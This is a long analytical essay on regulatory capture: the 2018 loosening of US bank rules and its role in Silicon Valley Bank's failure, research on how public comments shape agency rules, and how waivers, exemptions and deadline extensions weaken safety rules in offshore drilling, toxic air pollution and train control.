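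The Senate passed the bill in March 2018 by a two-thirds majority that included 17 Democrats, and the House followed in May. The House had already passed a much broader repeal in 2017, the Financial CHOICE Act, but Senate Democrats could block it.

Some supporters of a higher threshold were not bankers. The Congressional Research Service describes widespread support for raising the $50 billion figure, including from prominent regulators, but no consensus on how to change it. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on bank regulation after the crisis, had suggested about $100 billion. Barney Frank, the former Democratic congressman after whom the 2010 law is partly named, also thought $50 billion was too low, although by 2018 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which had a stake in where the threshold was set. This support is good evidence that $50 billion was a poor choice but much weaker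 evidence for $250 billion, since a $100 billion threshold would have kept most of the middle group under the old standards.

### Why Democrats voted for it

In *Local Dependence* (2025), Daniel Roberts, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, tried to explain why 50 Democrats across the two chambers voted to loosen a law their own party had written. He thinks the usual account, in which rich firms quietly influence lawmakers, fits this case badly. The debate was public, since Trump had campaigned on undoing Dodd-Frank and Senator Elizabeth Warren openly attacked the Democrats who supported the bill. In addition, the main beneficiaries were small and regional banks, which had less money for lobbying than Wall Street did.

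Roberts argues instead that legislators feared losing their local banks. When compliance costs rise, a small bank may sell itself to a larger one, which then closes branches. A regional bank may lend less to risky borrowers, or threaten to sell itself and take its headquarters jobs elsewhere.

To test this, he measured the share of each House district's bank deposits held by small banks and by regional banks, as a proxy for lending. He also estimated how many people in each district worked at bank headquarters, and added data on banks' campaign contributions. He then checked which of these predicted a yes vote among House Democrats, controlling for ideology, election margins and district features.

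Democrats from districts that relied on small banks were more likely to vote yes, regardless of how much banks had given them. Headquarters jobs at regional banks predicted a yes vote only in combination with contributions from banks. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus also supported the bill more often than otherwise similar House Democrats. Roberts suggests that regional banks had cut lending to riskier borrowers in their poorer districts, but his evidence for this is weaker, and the key interaction was not statistically significant in his main model. In preliminary interviews about the Senate, he heard that support was "always more about the economic significance of the bank to the members' geographic area".

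These are correlations from one vote, and deposits are only a rough guide to where larger banks lend. The contributions data also include money given after the vote. More importantly for the threshold, the strongest result concerns small banks, which were far below $50 billion. A member from a rural district may have voted for the bill's mortgage and reporting relief and accepted the higher threshold along with it. The bill could therefore get a lot of attention while the threshold got little, so the case is less of a problem for theories of quiet influence than Roberts suggests.

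His findings also make it harder to tell whether legislators were captured or were simply representing their districts, although banks worked to create the concern about local jobs. Lobbyists brought local bank executives to meetings to warn that regulation was hurting employment in the state. In 2015 the heads of three regional banks in Ohio wrote to Senator Sherrod Brown about the threshold, noting how many people they employed there.

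### Would SVB have met the old liquidity rule?

SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and said it needed $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that day.

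In its review seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. It found that the 2018 Act and the rules that followed had produced a weaker framework for a bank like SVB. It concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). Roberts cites this review when he writes that the original law would likely have averted SVB's failure and two others that spring, but his claim goes well beyond the review's conclusion. Travis Hill, vice chairman of the federal deposit insurer, took the opposite view, saying that the Act had "nothing to do with it" (quoted in regreport.info, *2019 legislation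 called blameless in SVB, recent bank failures*, 2023).

Much of the dispute is about the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares what a bank could quickly turn into cash with what it might have to pay out in a bad month:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The full rule required at least 100%. Regulators set the assumptions about outflows, for example that customers of the largest banks would withdraw 3% of insured deposits and a much larger share of uninsured ones. They also limited which assets count and how much. Cash and US government bonds (Treasuries) are Level 1 assets, which count in full. Mortgage bonds guaranteed by federal housing agencies are Level 2A assets, which can make up no more than 40% of the total that counts. A bank with $30 billion of Level 1 assets can count at most $20 billion of these mortgage bonds.

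The Fed says SVB would have faced the full rule because of its foreign exposure. Russo says having more than $50 billion in assets was enough, but that appears to be a mistake. Size alone would have brought SVB only under the lighter rule, and Russo later argues that SVB could have qualified for the lighter rule by cutting its foreign exposure.

The table compares estimates of SVB's ratio. Russo reports two by Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, and one by Greg Feldberg of Yale. According to Finadium, Feldberg worked from public accounts and found SVB $18 billion short at the end of 2022. The Fed used the detailed liquidity reports SVB had filed with it. Figures marked with an asterisk are rough and were calculated from the published ratios and shortfalls.

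| Estimate | Liquid assets | Assumed 30-day outflow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson, lower outflow | $52.5 billion* | $52 billion | 101% |
| Nelson, higher outflow | $52.5 billion* | $70 billion | 75% |
| Feldberg | $53 billion | $71 billion | 75% |
| Federal Reserve, December 2022 | $79 billion* | $87 billion* | 91% |

Nelson and Feldberg use almost the same figures for SVB's assets, so whether SVB passes depends on how many depositors they assume would leave. The Fed had better data than either. It estimated that SVB was below 100% at every month-end in the year before it failed, falling to 73% in September 2022 and at 83% in February 2023, when it was about $14 billion short. With the same assets, SVB would therefore almost certainly have broken the full rule, but it would have met the reduced version in every one of those months.

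But a bank that had to meet the full rule would have held different assets. A footnote in Clifford Chance's *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023) credits Feldberg with the point that SVB could easily have complied by swapping mortgage bonds for long-dated Treasuries. Every extra $3 of Treasuries would have let it count another $2 of mortgage bonds toward the rule. On his figures, swapping about $11 billion would have closed the $18 billion gap. Long-dated Treasuries also lose value when interest rates rise, so SVB could have met the rule and kept much the same exposure to the interest-rate risk that ruined it.

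### Would the old rules have prevented the failure?

Russo argues that no reasonable liquidity rule could have stopped the run. SVB faced withdrawals of $142 billion, twice the 30-day outflow in Feldberg's estimate, so it would have needed a liquidity ratio of about 200% to cover them. This is a good argument that a bank at 100% could not have paid everyone. But Russo assumes that depositors would have panicked in the same way at a stronger bank, and the panic began when SVB announced a loss and asked for new capital. The Fed thinks that under the old rules SVB might have raised capital earlier or held a different mix of assets. Either change might have made the announcement unnecessary.

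Russo also calculated that raising SVB's ratio from 75% to 100% would have cut the chance of a solvent bank running out of liquid assets by only 0.6 percentage points. His model draws each quarter's deposit growth from a bell curve fitted to SVB's history since 2001, with the variance quadrupled to represent a crisis. Even then, withdrawals on the scale of March 2023 would be more than 11 standard deviations from the average, making them practically impossible in the model. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a higher ratio would have reduced the risk of such a run. Russo could reply that the model covers only solvent banks and SVB's solvency was in doubt, but then the calculation has little bearing on why SVB failed.

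Finance professor Darrell Duffie thinks the cause was too little capital, not too little liquidity. He also observes that depositors at large banks now flee much faster than in earlier runs. The old capital rules would have helped somewhat, because they made banks like SVB subtract from their capital any unrealized losses on bonds classed as available for sale, though not losses on bonds they planned to hold to maturity. This would have cut SVB's main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum.

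SVB would also have taken its first Fed stress test in 2020 instead of 2024, but that test might not have exposed the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 had Treasury rates falling, while SVB lost money because they rose. The stress tests that the old rules required SVB to run itself were more likely to have exposed the problem, since SVB would have had to consider risks specific to its business.

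Supervisors may not have needed more warnings. They made six findings about SVB's liquidity management near the end of 2021, and three more about its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022, but took no public enforcement action. The 2018 Act may have mattered more before that. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Congress itself had exempted banks of that size, and SVB was one of them just before its assets tripled, from $70 billion at the end of 2019 to $209 billion at the end of 2021. Closer supervision in that period might have corrected SVB's risk management while the bank was still small enough to fix easily.

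Hill's claim that the Act had nothing to do with SVB's failure is therefore too strong. A spokesman for Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, also went too far when he said one could draw "a direct line" from deregulation to the crisis. The old rules would probably have made SVB somewhat safer, but nobody has shown that they would have prevented its failure.

### Other banks, and attempts to tighten the rules again

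SVB relied unusually heavily on uninsured deposits, so its failure is a poor guide to how other banks responded to the 2018 change. Roberts reviews research on the opposite change, when banks came under the stricter standards. Those banks contributed less to risk in the financial system, but they also lent less to businesses, and small-business lending fell especially in poorer areas. This suggests that loosening the standards would bring back some lending and some risk. The research does not measure what the exempted banks did after 2018, which could differ, for instance if they kept the risk controls they had already paid for.

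Three of the four largest bank failures in American history did not quickly bring the old rules back. In March 2023, Slodysko and Sweet saw no sign of a bipartisan coalition in Congress to restore them. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that the Fed would revisit its rules for banks above $100 billion. In July 2023 regulators proposed that all such banks count unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, but they had not adopted the proposal when the administration changed in January 2025. American Banker's *Former Fed officials* describes a 2024 paper in which Tarullo and another former Fed governor, Jeremy Stein, called for applying the full liquidity ratio to smaller banks than the 2019 rules did.

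### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test first requires a definite statement of the public interest. Here that could be the purpose of the 2010 standards, which was to stop one large bank's failure from endangering others without reducing lending or raising compliance costs too much. This purpose is definite enough to meet the requirement.

The second requirement is that policy shifted away from the public interest, and the evidence for this differs between the two parts of the change. Raising the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion looks mostly like a correction, because independent regulators had supported it, although the inspector general's finding counts against that view. The case for loosening the rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets was weaker. It rested on the claim that their failure would not threaten the wider financial system, but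 the failure of SVB and Signature in 2023 led to a federal rescue and fears of contagion. Policy clearly shifted towards the industry's interest and probably shifted away from the public's. Confirming the shift away from the public interest would require weighing the added risk against the lending that the old standards discouraged, which nobody has done convincingly.

For the third requirement, the evidence of intent is unusually good, because midsize banks openly sought a higher threshold and SVB's chief executive lobbied for lighter treatment. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker, because Republicans already wanted to loosen Dodd-Frank, many experts thought $50 billion was too low, and some Democrats were protecting local lending. Lobbying may still explain why a bill for community banks raised the threshold as high as $250 billion.

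The test is therefore partly met, and capture remains unproven for both the Act and the 2019 rules. The rules are especially hard to judge by what Congress intended, because Congress left the choice to the Fed. Settling the question would require records of who proposed $250 billion and why, and of what the Fed's staff advised before the agencies dropped the foreign-exposure test.

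## How much do public comments change rules, and in whose favour?

In 2018 Congress changed the statute behind bank supervision, and agencies then rewrote many of the detailed rules. Agencies normally rewrite rules through notice and comment. Because the comments are public, researchers can compare what commenters asked for with what the agency did. Their studies suggest that comments change some rules and that businesses gain more from commenting than other commenters do. But their findings differ on how much comments matter, and few of the studies separate changes to existing rules from new rules.

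### How an agency changes a rule

An agency often starts by talking privately to the people a rule would affect. It then drafts a proposal, which the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews if the change is important enough. The agency then publishes the proposal, and people usually have a month or two to comment.

Staff then read the comments and decide what to change. They must answer the significant ones when they issue the final rule. Courts long treated this duty as part of checking whether a rule was arbitrary. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, the Supreme Court began treating it as a separate procedural requirement about a decade ago. An important rule goes back to the White House before the agency publishes it, and outsiders can ask for meetings there too. Opponents can still challenge the final rule in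 court.

Agencies have some control over how much pressure they face. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose more complicated rules and set shorter timetables, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). These tactics can protect a strict rule from lobbyists, but an agency could presumably also use them to weaken a rule before its defenders had time to object.

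### Where a rule can be narrowed

Firms rarely need to attack a whole rule. Fan and Yao (2026) point out in *Who Gets Heeded?* that commenters mostly contest particular duties, through details such as thresholds, exemptions and deadlines. In the battery example, operators might ask the agency to exclude buildings with sprinklers from the definition of "warehouse", to exempt operators who have never had a fire, or to allow three more years to comply. All three requests would leave the six-monthly inspections in the rule but reduce the number of warehouses inspected.

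The Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that stops banks from speculating with their own money, shows how much can depend on such details. In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) read what law and consulting firms told their clients about the differences between the proposed and final versions. The firms stressed changes to, among other things, which trades still counted as serving customers, which investment funds the rule covered, when banks had to comply, and what they had to measure.

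A higher cost estimate affects a rule less directly, by giving the agency a reason to remove a duty. When the Federal Reserve proposed a cap on debit-card fees in 2010, American Express objected that nobody had analysed the costs and benefits. It also hired a Princeton economist, who argued that applying the cap to the company would also hurt merchants and consumers.

### What firms gain by commenting

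Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over rules. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from businesses were more likely to change a rule than comments from labour and consumer groups, and that the changes were more deregulatory. Libgober and Carpenter argue that this result does not take account of what the proposal contained. If an agency starts with a proposal that is unusually hard on business, later changes may only bring the rule back to where the agency wanted it.

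Libgober and Carpenter therefore used share prices. Traders have already formed expectations about the final rule, including how far the agency will retreat from its proposal, so prices should move only if the announcement surprises them. For each announcement by the Federal Reserve under Dodd-Frank, the study measured how a financial firm's share price moved over periods of up to an hour, after subtracting the movement of the market. It then ranked that movement against the same firm's movements at the same time on the previous 200 trading days. A rank of 50 is an ordinary result and a rank of 95 is an unusually good one. The main comparison was

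rank of firm *i* after rule *j* = usual level for firm *i* + average effect of rule *j* + θ × *C*

where *C* is 1 if the firm commented on the rule and 0 if it did not. The number θ is therefore the commenters' advantage over silent firms. For final rules it came to between 5 and 7 points, depending on the period measured.

Libgober and Carpenter estimate that a 5-point advantage was worth $3.2 billion to the commenting firms, and a 12-point advantage $7.8 billion. The higher figure looks doubtful because the 12 points appear to be the gap between American and foreign commenters, and the foreign ones did slightly worse than firms that did not comment. American commenters were only about 7 points ahead of the firms that did not comment. Libgober and Carpenter also ran a check with random announcement times and random firms, in which the commenters' average rank after final rules looked less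 remarkable than the main results suggest, but this check did not compare commenters with firms that did not comment.

These gains could easily justify the cost of a comment. One law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter on the Volcker Rule, according to a 2011 New York Times article that Libgober and Carpenter quote. Few members of the public could pay that, and a campaign group would need a good reason to spend so much on one definition.

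One of the two rules the study followed closely was the Volcker Rule. The proposed version had an appendix for telling forbidden speculation apart from trading on behalf of customers, which presumed that certain trades were forbidden unless the bank could show otherwise. Morgan Stanley asked regulators to delete the appendix, Goldman Sachs objected to such presumptions, and the final rule left the appendix out. Firms whose comments the regulators cited on this subject had an average rank of about 64 in the first hour, about 8 points above the other commenters. With only thirty commenting firms, that difference could easily be chance.

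The debit-card rule is easier to follow because most of the dispute was about one number, the maximum fee per transaction. The Federal Reserve first proposed 12 cents, and payment companies' shares fell 7%. The final rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05% of the transaction's value, and the shares rose 5%. Merchants and consumer groups had wanted a low cap, so the companies gained partly at their expense. The increase alone does not show capture, because 12 cents might have been too low to cover the cost of a transaction.

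### Influence before the proposal and at the White House

An agency may already have made its main decisions by the time the public can comment. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec collected records of who met regulators about the Volcker Rule between the passage of Dodd-Frank and the release of the proposed rule. Libgober and Carpenter combined her records with the firms' share prices and ranked each firm's return in the hour after the proposal came out against its returns in other hours. Each additional meeting was associated with a rank about 2 points higher. Goldman Sachs had 27 meetings, and its return in that hour was the highest of all the hours compared.

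This shows that a study limited to comments can miss an important part of the process. It does not prove that the meetings helped the firms. Firms with the most at stake have the strongest reason to ask for meetings, and their shares would also rise most if the proposal turned out milder than traders had feared. Regulators deleted the appendix only after the comment period, so early access did not settle everything.

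A firm that fails to persuade an agency can try again with the White House officials who review the agency's rules. Libgober and Carpenter cite work by Haeder and Yackee (2015) on meetings at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, and a later study of business meetings at the White House, as evidence that important changes also happen outside the comment process.

### Evidence that comments often change little

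*When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, studied rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes in response to more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but to significantly fewer of the substantive requests. Agencies replied at length to objections to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response.

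In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

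An agency can cite a comment without conceding its point. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) used citations to measure how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, responded to comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022. By this measure, higher-quality comments did better, but powerful members, such as committee chairs, did no better than others. This is encouraging for anyone who wants agencies to weigh arguments, though it may show only which comments the agency thought it had to answer.

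However, a firm that comments in support of a proposal gets what it wants if the agency leaves the text alone. Love's two-thirds figure therefore measures how often agencies cited a comment without changing the binding text to match, not how often commenters failed to get what they wanted.

Fan and Yao used language models to extract individual duties from the proposed and final rules in 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, and to match 70,075 comments to those duties. Of the 12,243 proposed duties, the EPA revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Much of this gap may exist because some rulemakings attract more comments and also change more. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was too uncertain to distinguish from no link. The EPA also revised duties at similar rates whichever side commenters took,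 changing 62% of those that drew an opposing comment and 68% of those that drew a supporting one.

Only 684 of the duties drew any comment, so most revisions were to duties that nobody in the sample had mentioned. But the sample is probably missing many detailed letters from industry. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and many organizations comment this way, yet Fan and Yao had only 1,634 comments recovered from attachments, compared with 68,441 typed into the website. They also did not record whether a revision made a duty stricter or weaker. Their results are evidence against the idea that agencies just count support and opposition, but they don't show whether industry gets the changes it wants.

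Other groups can also win changes. Maraam Dwidar found, according to the Niskanen Center, that agencies were especially likely to change a rule when comments came from coalitions of diverse organizations. Mass campaigns of near-identical letters seem to have little measurable effect. A consumer group with limited money might therefore do better to recruit a few unlikely allies than to collect thousands of signatures.

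### Who supplies the information

In a survey by Topazian and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, thinks this gives well-resourced firms a way to dominate. In a 2010 article, she called it "information capture", meaning that regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. This can happen even when the information is accurate. An agency has to consider every significant point or risk losing in court, so a firm that submits a thousand pages decides how much of the staff's time goes to its concerns. Groups without engineers or lawyers may be unable to check or answer the material.

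*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that fits this account. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests submitted enormous comments that appeared aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Organized interests rarely need to threaten a lawsuit openly. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators. According to Fan and Yao's summary, most comments only gave information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress.

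The evidence on AI is less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information). It compared comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society organizations 2.3 times as many, and government bodies 2.2 times as many. The gap between universities and businesses was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

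Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Companies did not overwhelm these agencies with references. But Wagner's argument is largely about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also left out reports and other files attached to comments, although few submissions had more than one attachment. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a developer may tell an agency something nobody else knows, such as the results of its own unpublished safety tests, without citing anything.

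Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and the gap was especially large for legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses and their associations divide the work, so looking only at letters from businesses would understate what the industry supplies. Self-citation was less specific to industry than they had expected. 38 commenters accounted for 55% of it, and of those, 13 were civil society organizations and 10 were businesses.

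The study cannot say which comments worked, because many of the dockets have not led to any regulation.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Even when a final rule matches a firm's comment, the firm may not have caused the match. Libgober and Carpenter explain the difficulty by asking how commenters would have done if they had stayed silent. Write *C*₁ for how they actually did, *C*₀ for how they would have done without commenting, and *A*₀ for how the silent firms did. Researchers can observe only *C*₁ and *A*₀, and the gap between those has two parts:

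*C*₁ − *A*₀ = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*C*₀ − *A*₀)

The gap between commenters and silent firms combines the effect of commenting with the lead that commenters would have had anyway. Suppose that commenters have an average rank of 57 and silent firms 50. If private meetings had already raised the commenters to 54, their letters added only 3 of the 7 points. Libgober and Carpenter regard the theory that early meetings produced the lead as the only established one under which commenting might have had no effect at all.

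The comparison can also understate influence. If one bank's letter persuades regulators to delete an appendix, every bank that trades for customers benefits, including those that wrote nothing. The gain then raises both *A*₀ and *C*₁, so it cancels out of the gap. Trade associations seek this kind of shared gain, and the study did not count their comments.

Lawyers told Libgober and Carpenter that an agency may propose an extreme rule so that it can later show a court that it compromised. For example, a battery regulator that wants yearly inspections might propose quarterly ones, then settle for yearly ones after operators object. The operators' comments would appear to have changed the rule substantially, even though the agency got what it had wanted from the start.

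Finally, an agency may change a rule because a comment is right. Share prices show that investors expected a firm to gain, but a firm can also gain when an agency corrects a mistake. A researcher who wanted to show regulatory capture would also have to show that the change moved the rule away from the public interest.

### What this says about revising an existing rule

The evidence is weaker for revisions than for new rules. Libgober and Carpenter studied rules written to carry out a new statute. Fan and Yao chose rulemakings by date and number of comments, not by whether they created or amended a rule. Because agencies use the same procedure for both, some findings probably apply to revisions too, such as the advantage of early access and expert lawyers, but the estimated size of the effect may not.

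Most of these studies also measure change from the wrong starting point for this purpose. They compare the proposal with the final rule, but a revision starts from the rule already in force:

total change = (proposal − existing rule) + (final rule − proposal)

Suppose the battery operators privately persuade the agency to propose inspections every 24 months instead of every 6. Neighbours object, and the agency settles on 18. A study that compares the final rule with the proposal would count this as a win for the neighbours, because the interval is 6 months shorter than proposed, even though it is 12 months longer than under the original rule.

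Delay also has a different effect when an agency is weakening a rule than when it is adopting one. Firms do not have to obey a new safety rule while the agency is still answering comments on it, so they benefit from a long process with many comments. When the agency proposes to weaken a rule, the stricter version normally stays in force until the agency finishes. The rule's defenders may then benefit from submitting long comments, if they have the resources to write them.

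## How do waivers, exemptions and delays weaken a safety rule?

A waiver, an exemption or a later deadline can free firms from a duty sooner than rewriting the rule would. Some firms deserve this relief, because the required equipment may not exist yet or the rule may not suit their site. But the relief can stay in place after these problems are solved.

### How a waiver works

Most waivers start with an application. For example, a battery operator might install electronics that check every gas detector hourly, then ask the agency to excuse it from the six-monthly inspections. The law that allows waivers also sets what the operator must show, often that its own method is at least as safe as the required one, or that nobody can comply yet. An official then decides, usually without inviting public comments. Depending on the law, the agency may publish the application and the reasons for its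 decision, only the decision, or nothing.

The power to grant waivers can help keep a rule strict. Without it, an agency might have to weaken a requirement for everyone because it was wrong for a few unusual sites. Officials can also refuse to renew a waiver after an accident, which is much quicker than amending a rule.

Waivers draw less attention than amendments, partly because each one is so small. An amendment changes one text for every firm, so a single journalist can read it and explain what it does. If 60 warehouses each get a waiver, someone has to read all 60, if the agency publishes them at all, and none is newsworthy on its own. Yet if the agency let 60 of the country's 100 warehouses switch to inspections every two years, the average share of dead detectors would rise from 5% to about 13% without any amendment to the rule. That is more than half the increase that would result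 from switching all 100 warehouses.

Competitors are the most likely to object when an agency exempts one operator from inspections, because they still have to pay for their own and know enough to argue against the exemption. If the agency exempts the whole industry, no operator has that reason to object.

### Waivers from the offshore drilling rule

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to close a well in an emergency, failed to seal it. In 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the Interior Department agency that regulates offshore drilling, responded with the Well Control Rule. Among other things, the rule set how often crews must test a blowout preventer, how long each test must last and which parts they must inspect.

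BSEE granted 1,679 waivers from the rule over about two years, or roughly 70 a month, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *DOI Lets Offshore Oil Companies Off the Hook from Safety Testing* (2019). The House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Democrats grill offshore drilling safety agency on permit waivers* puts the total at nearly 1,700. The two figures are not independent, because both come from Politico's reporting on records it got through a freedom of information request. Those records stop at the end of March 2018, according to The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Issuing Hundreds of Waivers on Well Safety Rules*. More than a third of the waivers concerned tests of blowout preventers, and hundreds of others concerned well casing and cement.

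BSEE's regulations let an operator use a different procedure if it is at least as safe as the required one. Many of the 1,679 waivers allowed companies to comply in this way, so the total does not measure how many tests crews skipped. Wells differ in depth, pressure and equipment, so a fixed procedure may suit some of them badly, and one well may need several waivers. But BSEE had not made the requests public, and in 2019 the committee's Democrats were still demanding unredacted permits. Outsiders who knew how many waivers BSEE had granted therefore could not check whether the other methods were as safe.

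BSEE was meanwhile relaxing the rule itself. In spring 2018 it proposed to drop detailed requirements for real-time rig monitoring and independent certification of blowout preventers. The Maritime Executive noted that this could turn many one-time waivers into permanent policy. The final version, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), changed the casing and cementing requirements, which BSEE had waived hundreds of times. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) defended the revision as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. Opponents sued, arguing that the department had failed to consider how the changes could make drilling more dangerous, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

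A large number of waivers can support either side of such a dispute. If hundreds of crews had safely used other methods, the original rule was probably too rigid. But if officials waived a test before crews had much experience with it, they did so knowing little about whether wells needed it. Determining which happened would require the waiver applications and each well's later safety record.

In 2022, under a new administration, BSEE proposed to tighten parts of the rule again, and it adopted a final version the next year. One proposed change would require operators to submit certain test results within 72 hours if no BSEE inspector could watch the test, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Submits Comment to DOI on Offshore Safety Standards*.

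### Presidential exemptions from toxic air rules

Toxic air pollution harms people gradually, so rules against it rarely follow a single accident. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits for several industries that emit substances such as mercury, which damages the nervous system, and ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The agency estimated that the new rules would cut cancer risk by up to 96% near petrochemical plants and up to 92% near plants that sterilize medical equipment.

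The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from such limits for up to two years if the technology to meet the limit is "not available" and the exemption serves national security. The president can renew an exemption for up to two years at a time. No president had used this power before 2025.

In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering several of the rules, and that in the meantime companies could ask for a presidential exemption just by sending an email. Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Exemptions for Polluters* reports that companies had about three weeks to apply and that hundreds did.

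President Trump exempted more than 180 plants that year. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, written by a lawyer for one of the groups suing over the exemptions, reports that they covered 71 coal-fired power stations, about a third of that industry. They also covered nearly 45% of commercial sterilizers, one of the two working copper smelters, and every plant that makes coke for steelmaking or processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. Fifty petrochemical plants received exemptions in 2025 and another 20 in July 2026. Each proclamation was little more than a page long.

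The argument for relief is that if nobody sells the equipment a plant needs to comply, enforcing the deadline can only close the plant. Closing plants that sterilize medical instruments could leave hospitals without instruments they depend on. According to a complaint filed by the environmental law group Earthjustice (2025), the president determined that technology that would allow coke ovens to comply on time did not exist "in a commercially viable form".

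The EPA's records make the president's determination hard to accept for many of the plants. About six weeks before he made it, the agency had concluded in a public rulemaking that coke ovens would not face significant immediate difficulty in complying. *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, a page by the Natural Resources Defense Council, another of the groups suing, says that most of the exempted coal plants already had the necessary technology installed. Some of the waived duties, such as regular checks for leaks, were not about technology. These points come from one side of a lawsuit and do not show that every exempted plant could have complied. But the plaintiffs are relying on evidence that the government collected, and a short proclamation covering a whole industry does not address that evidence plant by plant.

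The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* records that twelve environmental groups filed the first suit, over the coal plants, in June 2025. Its entry on *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* covers a January 2026 suit over 40 sterilizers. By August 2026 there were five suits in the federal district court in Washington, and the parties still disputed whether a court could review the exemptions. The government argues that it cannot, because Congress left the determination to the president. If the government wins, no plaintiff will be able to enforce the condition about technology, even though it will still be in the statute.

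It is less clear that the industries captured this decision. They asked for the exemptions and gained from them, but the administration had invited them to ask. It was also already reconsidering the rules, so it might have granted much the same relief with very little lobbying.

### The train control deadline

In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015. The system compares a train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, and brakes the train if the driver does not. It needs radio-linked equipment on locomotives and along the track. Railroads often run trains on each other's lines, so their equipment must also work together.

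The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Positive Train Control* (2013) that most railroads expected to miss the deadline. For a 2015 report with the same main title, GAO reviewed 29 railroads and found that 20 expected to finish one to five years late. Only five expected to have the technology working on their own tracks in time.

Freight and passenger railroads warned that they would probably shut down major routes if Congress did not extend the deadline for installing train control, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). A bill to extend it had stalled after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia that May, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Safety experts said train control would have prevented the derailment, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. Congress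 passed an extension in October.

The railroads' threat to stop trains put pressure on Congress, but their claim was well supported. GAO, which had no stake in delay, also urged Congress to let regulators extend the deadline. The threat is therefore weak evidence of capture, although the railroads might have been closer to finishing if they had spent more in the early years.

The new deadline was the end of 2018. A railroad could have up to two more years only if it met conditions Congress had set, which included installing all of its equipment and acquiring the radio spectrum it needed. According to GAO, the Federal Railroad Administration had to grant the extension to any railroad that met these conditions. Officials therefore could not be more generous to a favoured railroad or refuse one that had done the work.

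Progress was still slow. Three months before the 2018 deadline, the chairman of a Senate hearing said that nine commuter railroads were at risk of failing to qualify for more time (U.S. Senate, 2018). GAO (2018) found that only one of the 40 railroads covered by the law had applied for an extension by early September. But in the last days of 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that train control was operating on every route where the law required it.

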